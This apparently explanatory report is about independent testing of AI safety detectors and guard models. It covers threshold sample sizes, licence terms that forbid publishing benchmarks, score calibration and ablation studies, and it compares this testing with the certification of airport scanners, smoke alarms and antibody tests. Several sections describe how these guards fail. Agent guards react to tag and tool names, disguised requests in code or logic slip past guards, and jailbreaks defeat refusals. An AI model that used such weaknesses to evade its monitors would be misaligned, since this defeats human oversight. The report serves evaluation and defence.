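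All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. The 500 SAA prompts that came with MTK were variations on a single harmful request, so they contained much less information than 500 different requests would. To check the results, Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set of 850 requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. These rates were close to those on the original set, but the researchers couldn't have known in advance that they would be.

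Setting a threshold also requires a minimum sample size. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs manipulated to fool a classifier, gives a rule that keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below a target if future harmless inputs resemble the sample. With scores from $n$ harmless inputs, the lowest target the rule can meet without switching the detector off is $1/(n+1)$. A target of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 scores, and the 200 Dolly prompts could not support a target below about 0.5%.

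Even when samples are above the minimum size, each new one gives a slightly different threshold. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) found substantial drift in the false-alarm rate of a detector for watermarked AI text, and they want developers to report how much the rate varies between samples. HiveTrace publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals for its leaderboard of guard models. It warns readers that small differences in rank may therefore be insignificant, but doesn't help them decide which differences are small.

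### Contracts that forbid publication

A customer with full access and enough prompts may still have no right to publish what it finds. HiddenLayer's *End User License Agreement* (last updated February 2026) covers a security platform that includes protection for AI systems in use. It treats the results of any test a customer runs with the software as HiddenLayer's confidential information. Mindgard, another AI security company, forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its *End User License Agreement*.

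Software companies have used terms that restrict publishing benchmarks since the 1980s, when Oracle's database did badly in a benchmark by computer scientist David DeWitt. Engineers still call them DeWitt clauses. In a forum thread titled *DeWitt Clause*, a Google Cloud customer concluded from the company's terms that nobody may publish benchmarks of its Spanner database without written consent.

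Companies include these clauses because they reasonably fear misleading tests. Some of the guard models in Young's study probably ran with the wrong settings, and a competitor could misconfigure a detector on purpose. But a ban also stops careful tests. It lets the company consent to publication when a customer's result is good and refuse when it is bad, which makes outside tests as selective as the company's own.

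AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles the same fear better. Its service terms allow customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to replicate them, so AWS can rerun a flawed test and show what went wrong. The terms also let AWS benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own contracts forbid it. That may discourage rival companies from testing, but it doesn't threaten universities.

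Other contracts are less clear. The lists of forbidden uses in Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) and Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) don't mention benchmarks, and neither does the code of conduct in HiddenLayer's newer *Master Terms* (2026). But Guardrails AI forbids customers from disclosing "any data contained in the Platform" to outsiders, which a cautious lawyer might apply to test results. Gray Swan forbids using its services for "offensive" activity, which might cover testing a harm detector, since such a test consists largely of offensive prompts. All three companies ban reverse engineering. That shouldn't affect a test that only counts errors, but it could stop a tester from working out what the detector reacts to.

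Researchers who test the language models themselves have similar problems. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of several platforms and found them unclear about whether some legitimate research, including security research, is allowed. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, people who test AI for safety have no protection comparable to the company promises and US Department of Justice guidance that people who look for flaws in ordinary software can rely on. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour for outside evaluation.

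The owner of a test can restrict publication too. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a set of safety tests for AI systems. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any results except MLCommons' official ones. This prevents a company from running part of the test under favourable conditions and advertising the score, but also prevents an independent tester from reporting that a product did badly.

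### Why results expire

A test result applies only to the version that the tester ran. Developers retrain detectors often because attackers change their methods, and retraining shifts the scores. In Cisco's example, a customer chooses a setting that flags about 1 in 1,000 requests, and an update could silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. Shire and Kim found that updating the language model underneath a probe can also make the probe's earlier results invalid, even if the probe itself hasn't changed.

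Cisco, which sells detectors for AI systems, has released a method for keeping the meaning of a score constant. Before each release, the developer runs the new model on a large sample of harmless inputs and works out what share of them exceeds each raw score. It then converts raw scores to a fixed scale. For false-alarm rates $q$ between 10% and 0.01%, the points that Berlin lists for this scale fit the formula

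$$\text{calibrated score} = -0.1 - 0.2\,\log_{10} q$$

A calibrated score of 0.3 always means a false-alarm rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 scores above 0.62 in the old version of the detector and above 0.81 in the new one, calibration converts both raw scores to 0.5, so a customer who blocks at 0.5 doesn't have to change anything.

Berlin tested the method on a public set of credit-card transactions. He fitted the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on another 139,315. The detector flagged 1.023% of this second group at the 1% setting, 0.1005% at the 0.1% setting, and 0.0093% at the 0.01% setting. The last figure is only 13 transactions, so the true rate could be anything from 0.005% to 0.016%.

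These results come from favourable conditions. Both groups of transactions were random parts of the same dataset, whereas a customer's prompts may be very different from the developer's sample. Tehabsim and colleagues showed how far false alarms can rise when the two differ. Berlin also reports results for only one fraud detector, so he tested the conversion but not an update from one model to the next.

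Even if the conversion works perfectly, it preserves only the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate. A developer could calibrate a useless detector in the same way, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1% while the detector caught nothing. Cisco tells customers that they still need to evaluate detection separately and watch for changes in their traffic. After an update, an outsider who trusted the calibration could run the 457 harmful prompts first and the thousands of harmless ones later. The outsider could also use Cisco's free software package, *FPRCal*, to apply the conversion to any detector that returns scores, without the developer's help.

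Readers who compare results also need to know who measured them and how. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for its detector software, describes a register of results. The register marks each figure as "published" if Mozilla.ai copied it from a source such as a model card, or "measured" if it comes from Mozilla.ai's own test program. The software puts two figures side by side only if they have the same version of the test data, label definitions, metric, threshold rule and test program. The register also marks detectors trained on the test data. It has no results yet for Lakera Guard or Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its sample entry has no field for the detector's version, so once the developer updates the model, readers may be unable to tell which version a figure describes.

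## What ablation shows that a re-run cannot

Suppose a company's rules require it to delete customers' data within ninety days, and a detector correctly flags a case where somebody kept the data for four hundred. The detector may have compared the case with the rule, or it may flag any text about a company keeping personal data. Re-running the detector won't show which, because it would flag the case again either way. A tester could find out by changing the limit to five hundred days and checking whether the flag disappears. The example comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that check text against written rules.

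In an ablation, the tester removes or replaces one part of a detector, its data or its input, and measures what changes, to learn whether the detector scores well for the reason its developer gives. A buyer needs to know this because a detector that applies rules should handle a new rule, whereas one that recognises suspicious-sounding text will keep flagging the same cases.

### Four kinds of ablation

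| What the tester removes or replaces | What stays fixed | What the tester measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input, such as a rule or a tag | The detector and the rest of the input | Changes in verdicts or scores | Verdicts are enough |
| A component, such as one processing stage | The other components, the data and the test | Change in error rates or AUROC | Weights and code |
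| Some of the training or reference data | The detector's design and the test | Error rates, especially on the kind of input withheld | The data, and the means to retrain |
| The whole detector | The AI system around it and the attacks | Harmful answers that reach the user, and harmless requests refused | Control of the system |

An outsider can usually change the input, even with a hosted service that returns only verdicts. The other three kinds of ablation need much more from the developer. With an openly released guard model, an outsider can build a system around the model and switch the model on and off, but retraining it without some of its data requires the training data, which developers seldom release.

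### Taking the rule away

Sadhu and colleagues, who work at Lexsi Labs, began with a detector of their own, an activation probe called the Internal Compliance Score. It needs about ten pairs of examples, each with one text that follows the rules and one that breaks them. If $a(x)$ is the language model's internal state at the last token of a text, and $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the average states for the two groups, the score is

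$$s(x) = a(x) \cdot \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{\lVert \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-} \rVert}$$

A higher score means that the text resembles the examples that follow the rules.

The test cases covered 20 areas, such as health privacy and financial regulation, and each consisted of a rule and a scenario. The researchers changed or removed either the rule or the scenario, and rebuilt the probe from scratch each time.

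| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC | Areas with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | – |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rules shuffled among cases in the same area | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rule from a different area | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 | 19 of 20 |

The last row is a positive control, a change that should lower the score. Without it, a reader might suspect that the test couldn't detect a drop.

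The probe evidently didn't need the rule, but this could be because the test is flawed. If every scenario labelled as a violation sounds like one, a detector will do well whether it applies the rule or never receives it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore tested a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on seven public benchmarks. They judged four of them unfit for testing whether a detector follows rules. On those four, the model's AUROC was between about 0.90 and 0.98.

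Two of the four results need qualifying. On DynaBench, the model reached 0.982 when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same test set. It did little better than chance when they trained it on the benchmark's official training data. On SafePyramid, the model that scored above 0.90 saw only the rule, and a model that saw only the conversation scored exactly 0.5. Sadhu and colleagues describe all four benchmarks as solvable by a model that never reads the policy, which is wrong for SafePyramid. Their broader point still holds there, since a detector could do well without comparing the rule with the conversation.

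### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

To avoid this problem, Sadhu and colleagues wrote cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives away the answer on its own. In one case, a bank may make simplified checks on a dormant account if the balance is below a limit that depends on the type of account. Both scenarios involve a balance of 2,500 dollars.

| | Scenario A: retail account | Scenario B: institutional account |
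|---|---|---|
| Rule 0: limit of 1,000 dollars for retail, 5,000 for institutional | Violation | Allowed |
| Rule 1: limit of 5,000 dollars for retail, 1,000 for institutional | Allowed | Violation |

Across the four cases, each rule and each scenario appears once with each correct answer. A detector that responds only to the scenario gives the same verdict in both cases that share a scenario, so it gets exactly two of the four right.

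Even a detector that uses both texts will fail if it merely adds up the evidence from each. Say its score is $f$ for the rule plus $g$ for the scenario, and it flags anything above a threshold $\tau$. To get all four cases right, it needs

$$f_0 + g_A > \tau, \qquad f_1 + g_B > \tau, \qquad f_0 + g_B \le \tau, \qquad f_1 + g_A \le \tau$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $f_0 + f_1 + g_A + g_B > 2\tau$, and adding the last two gives the opposite inequality, so no such detector exists. Somebody tossing a coin for each case would get all four right one time in sixteen.

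The researchers built 200 sets of four cases, with a computer assigning the labels by comparing the numbers.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, on three language models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
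| General language model, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The last row shows that the cases are solvable. It covers only 40 sampled sets, and one apparently dropped out, since 74.4% corresponds to 29 out of 39.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify text by their own fixed categories and never receive the rule, so their failure doesn't contradict anything their developers claim. The result for Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is more serious because its developers built it to apply whatever policy the user supplies. Sadhu and colleagues took 182 violations that LPG had flagged and replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which allows the same conduct. LPG's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. Yet when LPG was asked which rule applied, it gave the correct position in the list 91–95% of the time.

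The researchers still overstate their results when they write that deleting the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested, since deleting it changed 44.5% of LPG's verdicts on these violations. The crossed cases also all depend on comparing a number with a limit, so a detector that handles numbers badly would fail them even if it could follow a rule such as "never share medical records".

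Sadhu and colleagues also applied a strict test to their own probe, and it failed. They had decided before running any experiments that the probe must clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in only 11. An earlier calculation had given 13 because a programming error left out one baseline and a rounding error wrongly passed another area. The missing baseline was a sentiment measure trained on film reviews. It had an average AUROC of 0.914 and was the strongest baseline in 14 areas, so much of what the probe detects may be an unfavourable tone. By publishing the failure, they gave up the claim that their probe reliably beats such baselines.

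### Replacing components and withholding data

Sadhu and colleagues also replaced parts of the probe one at a time. Averaging the internal states over all tokens, instead of using only the last token, lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.853. Using medians instead of means to summarise the examples made almost no difference. The probe's performance therefore depends much more on the choice of token than on the choice between means and medians.

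The most revealing ablation replaced the learned direction with a random one. A random direction should give an AUROC of 0.5, but it averaged 0.714. The procedure for building the probe tries 17 layers of the language model and keeps the one that does best on labelled examples, which raises even a random direction's score, just as reporting the best of $k$ test results raises the reported score. The probe's 0.952 is still well above 0.714, but the gap is about half the gap from 0.5.

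To test the role of the training data, the researchers pooled examples from eleven datasets and withheld one at a time. On the withheld datasets, the probe and a bag of words both averaged 0.728. The probe averaged 0.849 when it had examples from the same dataset. When it learned only from rule-compliance cases, it scored 0.552 on safety datasets such as ToxicChat, which is little better than chance. GradSafe, a jailbreak detector that compares prompts with reference examples, had an AUROC of 0.564 on compliance cases with its original references and 0.908 with sixteen pairs of compliance examples. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar dependence when they replaced MTK's reference prompts. A developer that advertises a general method should therefore say which examples its figure depends on.

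### A shortcut audit of agent guards

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines guards that approve or block AI agents' actions. It distinguishes three levels of inference: that a simple cue predicts the test's labels, that guards block more often when the cue is present, and that a guard's decision changes when the tester changes only the cue. Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next.

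Simple cues predicted the labels. In LinuxArena, a collection of agents' work on live computer systems, attacks tended to have shorter commands, and command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910. In AgentDojo-Traj, a set of single agent actions, a table of which tools were usually unsafe had an F1 of 0.901. When the researchers built the table without one domain, such as banking, and tested it on that domain, its F1 fell to 0.495. Most of that drop was unavoidable, because only 17.3% of actions used a tool that also appeared in another domain, and the table marked every unfamiliar tool as safe. These results don't show whether a guard uses the same cues.

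At the second level, the cue was the "information" tag that AgentDojo puts around text injected by an attacker. The researchers instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to act as a guard. It blocked 74.5% of safe actions with the tag in their history and 0.4% of those without it. But the tagged histories also differed from the untagged ones in many other ways, including the attack text itself.

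For the third level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 actions, half safe and half unsafe, before running any guard on the edited versions. They renamed the tag so that it called the text untrusted and external, replaced tool names with meaningless codes, or did both. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the file. They ran each version three times and mixed the versions together, so that any drift in the model's behaviour over time would affect all of them. Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version. Its false-alarm rates, worked out from the published accuracies and changes, were:

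| Version | False alarms on the 32 safe actions |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Tag renamed | 36% |
| Tool names replaced | 76% |
| Both edits | 48% |
| Spacing changed | 50% |

Across all 64 actions, the new tag lowered blocking by 8.33 percentage points and the coded tool names raised it by 11.46. Both effects remained after the researchers subtracted the placebo's effect. A developer could therefore publish quite different false-alarm rates for Haiku depending on how the test data named a tag.

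Neither effect was as large in the other guards. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the changes were 0.00 and +1.04 points. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, a guard model made for this task, changed its verdict on three of the 64 actions when the tag was renamed. Luna had blocked tagged safe actions 10.48 points more often than untagged ones, but renaming the tag had no net effect, so the association predicted the edit's effect poorly.

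Haiku's reaction may be reasonable. The new tag explicitly marks the text as coming from an untrusted source, and a guard may have good reason to be more careful with a tool whose name means nothing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the edits preserved the meaning of each action.

The audit also found a problem without making any edits. On another test set, AgentHarm-Traj, TS-Guard's F1 was 0.902 when every recorded step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally. Harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7, so counting by step gave much more weight to the harmful ones. Flagging every step would have given an F1 of 0.836.

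### Switching the detector off

A detector is usually one of several safeguards, so its effect on safety depends on what would have happened without it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argue for a comparison of this kind across the whole AI system. They want companies to test for dangerous abilities before adding safeguards and for compliance with dangerous requests afterwards. If a company reports only that its model refuses, readers can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or would reveal it after one successful jailbreak. Results from the abilities test alone would tell them nothing about the safeguards.

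A shorter version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), compares two models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 answered 70–75% of related knowledge questions correctly and Gemini only 45%, so a jailbreak of o1 would have been more dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used questions harmless enough to avoid refusals.

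For a detector, the tester should leave the model's own training in place and switch only the detector off and on. If the model would comply with a share $c$ of harmful requests, and the detector flags a share $d_c$ of those particular requests, then

$$\text{reduction in harmful answers} = c \times d_c$$

The published detection rate covers all harmful requests, including the ones the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model that complies with 40 of them, and the detector flags 900, a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 90% of the 40, it prevents 36 harmful answers and lowers the share of requests that get one by 3.6 percentage points. But wording that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the detector. If the 100 requests the detector misses include 30 of the 40, it prevents only ten harmful answers, a reduction of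 one percentage point, with the same 90% detection rate.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences. In one test, the guard model WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent to a Qwen model, but the number of harmful answers fell only from three to zero, because the model already refused most of the requests. In another, the researchers sent requests as images to Pixtral 12B. A guard that can process images cut harmful answers from 60% to 2%. With two text-only guards, the rates were 59% and 61%, because they received no part of the image.

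A detector that produces only a small reduction can still be useful, because it may stop a request if a new jailbreak defeats the model's training. To measure its value as a backup, a developer can repeat the comparison with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues point out that such a version may not exist, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. The developer would then have to make one. An outsider with access only to the finished service can't do that, and usually can't switch the detector off either.

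### How removal can mislead

Removing part of an input often changes more than the tester intended. On DynaBench, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.681 for LPG with the correct policy and 0.913 with no policy. LPG can process only 1,024 tokens, so removing the policy also left more room for the conversation, and the higher score does not by itself show that policies confuse LPG. A policy from an unrelated case gave 0.687, which is a fairer comparison with 0.681 because a policy took up space in both tests.

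*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia articles to a query made guard models more likely to return the verdict "safe". A tester who replaces a deleted rule with neutral text therefore needs to check how that text affects the verdict by itself.

Removing one cue may also have little effect because another cue makes up for it. The cases that Sadhu and colleagues used originally stated the outcome, such as a fine of 725,000 euros. Deleting this statement and rebuilding the probe lowered AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the scenario also gave away the answer. When either of two cues is enough, a tester who removes only one may wrongly conclude that the detector never used it. Removing both would reveal the dependence.

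If the tester rebuilds the detector after each removal, the new version can learn to rely on whatever is left. The test then shows whether a detector of that design needs the missing information. To find out whether the existing detector uses it, the tester has to leave the detector unchanged. Edits can also cancel each other out. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger renamed the tag and the tools together, Haiku's blocking changed by only −2.60 percentage points. Testing only the combined edit would have missed the much larger effect of each edit alone.

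### When the tester is wrong

An earlier draft by Sadhu and colleagues understated the performance of three guard models. These models can treat a case either as a user's request or as an AI system's response, and the researchers had used the request mode, which turned out to be weaker. This lowered WildGuard's AUROC by 0.090, Llama Guard 3's by 0.060 and Qwen3Guard's by 0.023. The researchers disclosed the mistake and corrected the AUROCs, but one table still lists WildGuard's AUPRC as 0.787, the figure for the weaker mode, instead of 0.886.

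Testing errors can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that hide a harmful request in code or formal logic. In real use, WildGuard would see only the disguised text, and it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 requests in that form. It blocked 98 when the testing program gave it the plain requests instead. The researchers found that the software they used and four other published testing programs didn't keep the two texts separate. For another defence, correcting this error reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 points to three, which was not statistically significant.

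Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, catalogue five ways in which tests that edit benchmark questions can go wrong without any sign in the published numbers. They found all five in their own work on two language models:

- The edit never reached the model. The researchers changed the labels of multiple-choice answers, but the program that scored the answers built its prompts from a different file.
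- The program couldn't read the answers. It understood only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.
- The scoring didn't follow the benchmark's own method. One model appeared to be 99% fair when it had in fact chosen the stereotyped sentence 99% of the time.
- The error bars treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the uncertainty of the difference unreliable.
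- The measure didn't suit the test. For some benchmarks a good model should change its answer after an edit, while for others it shouldn't.

While repairing an earlier fault, they introduced a scoring bug that produced changes of exactly zero, which looked like perfect stability. This is one case study of language models answering benchmark questions, not of safety detectors. But an edit that never reaches the detector is particularly dangerous in an ablation, because the result looks the same as if the detector didn't use the rule. Sadhu and colleagues' result for LPG is probably not an error of this kind, since deleting the rule did change many of LPG's verdicts.

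### What a fair ablation owes the developer

Developers have good reason to distrust a surprising ablation, and most of the faults above are avoidable. A fair protocol would include these steps:

- Test something the developer claims. A guard model with fixed categories hasn't broken a promise if it doesn't apply a customer's rule.
- Ask the developer to confirm the settings before the test. If the documentation allows several modes, run them all and report the best one alongside the others.
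- Save the exact text that reaches the detector, and include a change that ought to alter the result.
- Replace parts with something of similar length and form where possible, and have people who don't know the results check that each edited case still has the right label.
- Repeat the unedited inputs and add a placebo, so that readers can see how much the verdicts vary anyway.
- Remove parts separately and together, and state whether the detector stayed fixed or the tester rebuilt it.
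- Decide in advance what counts as failure, and apply the same standard to any detector of the tester's own.
- Publish a record of mistakes. Li and colleagues propose eight entries for each one, including how the tester found it, which results it affected, and the figures before and after the correction.

The developer should also receive the edited inputs and the detector's verdicts before publication, with a fixed period to point out errors. The developer should not be able to stop publication.

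## Industries where someone else tests the device before sale

Airport scanners, smoke alarms and blood tests make the same two kinds of error as safety detectors, and their makers have the same reasons to prefer flattering figures. But a government-recognised laboratory has to test whether a scanner model finds explosives before an airport can use it. Smoke alarms go through outside testing too. Makers of COVID-19 antibody tests didn't need an outside test before selling them in early 2020, and neither did the American company Evolv before it sold weapons scanners to schools.

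| | Airport explosives scanners | Smoke alarms | US antibody tests, spring 2020 | Evolv's weapons scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before sale or use | Hidden explosives, against a secret standard | Standard fires and cooking smoke, against a published standard | Blood samples of the maker's choice | None required |
| Tester | Government laboratory or recognised test centre | Accredited laboratory | The maker | – |
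| What the public sees | Approved models, but no error rates | A certification mark | Lists of authorised, pending and removed tests | A shortened test report |
| On failure | Airports can't use the model | No certification | From May 2020, the maker has to stop distribution | Customers find out in use |

### Airport scanners and secret standards

The United States certifies machines that search checked baggage for explosives under a 1990 law. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, sets the requirements, and the Transportation Security Laboratory in Atlantic City does the tests. Both are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Krenzien's *Transportation Security Laboratory Overview* describes the laboratory as the only one designated for the TSA's certification tests. An older DHS presentation lists 15 systems that the laboratory had certified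 since 1997.

The laboratory's director told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that a company may claim that its device detects certain explosives, but the laboratory may find otherwise.

The laboratory also helps companies improve scanners that aren't ready for certification, and staff who have worked on a scanner may be reluctant to fail it. Hallowell (2008) told the House of Representatives that the laboratory's testing has two independent functions and that a separate group runs the independent tests. This separation reduces the conflict of interest, but both groups still work for the same laboratory.

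In Europe, each country's test centre used to have its own methods. *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment* (Peral Pecharromán, 2014) lists the consequences, including high costs for manufacturers and uncertainty about how well installed equipment worked. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European governments, set up the Common Evaluation Process to solve this. The participating test centres use common methods to measure equipment against ECAC and EU performance standards. National authorities then use the results to decide what their airports may install, as ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains. The European Commission can also grant an "EU Stamp" to equipment that these centres have tested.

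Neither the TSA nor the European authorities publish the error rates a scanner has to meet. The security argument for withholding results is stronger for these scanners than for most AI safety detectors, because a bomber gets one attempt and can't learn by trial and error what the machine misses.

Outsiders still get some proof from ECAC (2026), a 29-page list of baggage scanners that gives each one's hardware, detection algorithm version, the standard it meets and the date. Analogic's SeleCT appears with algorithm 12.02.30 in July 2025 and again with algorithm 12.02.34 and different conveyor equipment in February 2026. The two configurations need separate entries because, according to ECAC, an evaluation is valid only for the exact configuration listed. A customer who calls OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" has no comparable assurance when the model changes.

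Readers of this list therefore know that a laboratory outside Analogic checked a particular version against a standard Analogic doesn't control, but they learn nothing that would help a bomber. An independent tester could do the same for safety detectors by publishing the version, standard and date of every pass while keeping its jailbreaks and pass marks secret.

A pass is much less informative than an error rate. A scanner that barely meets standard 3.1 looks the same as one that far exceeds it, and the public can't judge whether the standard is demanding enough. The list also omits failures, so a scanner that isn't on it may have failed or may never have been tested.

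A maker that can retake the test may also pass by luck. Suppose a standard requires a scanner to find at least 180 of 200 hidden explosives (an invented figure, since the real ones are secret), and the scanner's true detection rate is 87%. The scanner has about a 12% chance of passing a single test and about a 48% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. This is the same gain as from picking the best of $k$ results, except that a laboratory that runs all the attempts knows $k$ and can demand a larger test after a failure.

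Certification covers a model of machine, but an airport depends on individual machines, which may arrive damaged or wear out. Peral Pecharromán therefore also lists an acceptance test on site and routine tests after that. In the United States, the Transportation Security Laboratory also checks changes to the systems.

European approvals can lapse even if the machine works as well as before, because EU countries are not allowed to use equipment that meets only an expired standard. The UK government keeps its own list of approved models, the *Aviation security screening approved equipment list*, and accepts tests from recognised European centres as well as its own.

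### Smoke alarms and outdated test fires

The standards for smoke alarms, UL 217 in the United States and EN 14604 in Europe, are public, so anyone with a suitable laboratory can repeat the tests. The manufacturer gives samples to an accredited laboratory, which exposes them to a set of standard fires and checks whether they sound in time. After certification, inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that new alarms still match the samples that passed. Shoppers see only the certification mark, which doesn't include a detection rate.

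These tests protect people only if the test fires resemble real ones. UL found that polyurethane foam, common in modern furniture, produces smoke that differs from the smoke used in the UL 217 tests. A smouldering foam fire gives off a lot of smoke, while a flaming one spreads fast and produces small particles that are hard to detect, according to UL's summary of the later changes. The eighth edition of the standard, from 2015, added a test for each type of foam fire.

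It also added a test for false alarms, which uses broiling hamburgers. People may disable an alarm that goes off whenever they cook, leaving them without warning of a real fire. The 2013 US fire code required alarms between 6 and 20 feet from a stove to be certified as resistant to false alarms from normal cooking. NEMA's *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* (2018), from the manufacturers' trade association, explains that the deadline moved from 2016 to 2022, partly because the test still had to be developed.

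In 2016, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, ran 45 existing alarm models from eight manufacturers through the new tests, and none passed all of them. That was a large sample for a study of this kind, though CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, notes that NIST chose it for convenience. The results show that an alarm could be sold under the old standard and still fail a realistic fire or cooking test. They don't prove that the alarms were dangerous, because the manufacturers hadn't designed these models for the new tests.

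Later cooking experiments compared four alarm models certified under the eighth or a later edition of the standard with six older models. As a group, the newer models were not clearly better at avoiding false alarms from cooking smoke. One hamburger test may not represent enough kinds of cooking. It may still be useful, because the new fire tests push manufacturers to make alarms more sensitive, and the hamburger test limits how many extra false alarms this can cause.

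Changing the standard took a long time. UL (2018) announced more than 250 technical changes and a new laboratory to test for them. CPSC expected the new fire and cooking tests to become compulsory in May 2020, but the date later moved to 30 June 2024, almost nine years after the eighth edition came out. Intertek, an accredited laboratory, told manufacturers that it would withdraw any test report they hadn't updated by then. Furniture changes slowly enough that such a process is still somewhat useful, but attackers can invent a new kind of jailbreak in a week, so a fixed test for safety detectors would need new prompts far more often.

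### Antibody tests in spring 2020

An antibody test checks blood for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed manufacturers to sell such tests for COVID-19 after doing their own validation, without an emergency authorisation. Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) quotes the agency's reason, which was that these tests "are less complex than molecular tests". RAPS's *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests for COVID* (2020) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later said that the emergency had called for flexibility and that nobody was supposed to diagnose COVID-19 from an antibody test alone.

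By 4 May the FDA had authorised 12 antibody tests, but there were more than 200 others, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *FDA revises policy on COVID-19 serology tests*. The FDA pointed out in its defence that the policy had never allowed people to use unauthorised tests at home. Only certain laboratories could run them, and several of these had checked manufacturers' tests themselves before deciding which to use. So some outside testing took place, but each laboratory had to repeat it or rely on the manufacturer's figures.

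Government agencies organised an independent evaluation of COVID-19 antibody tests at the National Cancer Institute's Frederick National Laboratory, which ran the tests on blood samples whose antibody status it already knew. AMAC's *Food and Drug Administration COVID-19 Updates*, a reprint of the FDA's announcements, describes the first authorisation that relied on this evaluation. On 28 April the FDA opened a separate route to authorisation for tests that had gone through such a validation.

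G2 Intelligence's *Agency Draws a New Line on SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Serology Tests* gives the pass marks. The panel included 80 samples without antibodies to the virus, ten of them from people with HIV. A test for two types of antibody, IgM and IgG, had to detect at least 90% of positive samples overall and give false alarms on at most 5% of negative ones. If it reported the two types separately, it had to detect 70% of IgM cases and 90% of IgG cases. It also had to avoid reacting to HIV.

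Eighty samples are too few to measure a false-alarm rate well. A limit of 5% allows four false alarms among the 80, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would stay within that limit about 22% of the time. A test with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to 3.7%. The evaluation could still reject very bad tests quickly, which mattered more in May 2020 than ranking the good ones precisely.

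The pass marks were also modest for a disease that few people had caught. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, a test that just met both pass marks would correctly identify 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the positive results would be wrong, and the people who received those wrong results might take risks because they believed they were immune.

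On 4 May the FDA changed its policy. According to CDC's *FDA Updates Policy about Serology Tests for COVID-19* (2020), manufacturers now had to apply for authorisation and submit their validation data within ten business days of notifying the agency or of the new policy, whichever came later. Holland & Knight's *FDA Updates Policy for Antibody Tests for COVID-19* (2020) counted 170 manufacturers that had to do so. If the FDA couldn't authorise a test, it expected the manufacturer to stop distributing the test and removed the manufacturer from its website.

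In a letter of 29 May, the FDA (2020) referred to tests that were performing poorly in the government evaluation. By then it had removed 27 tests from its public list. Removal did not necessarily mean that a test had failed, because the removal list also included tests that manufacturers had withdrawn voluntarily and tests without a pending application, according to the River Cities' Reader's reprint of the FDA's announcement.

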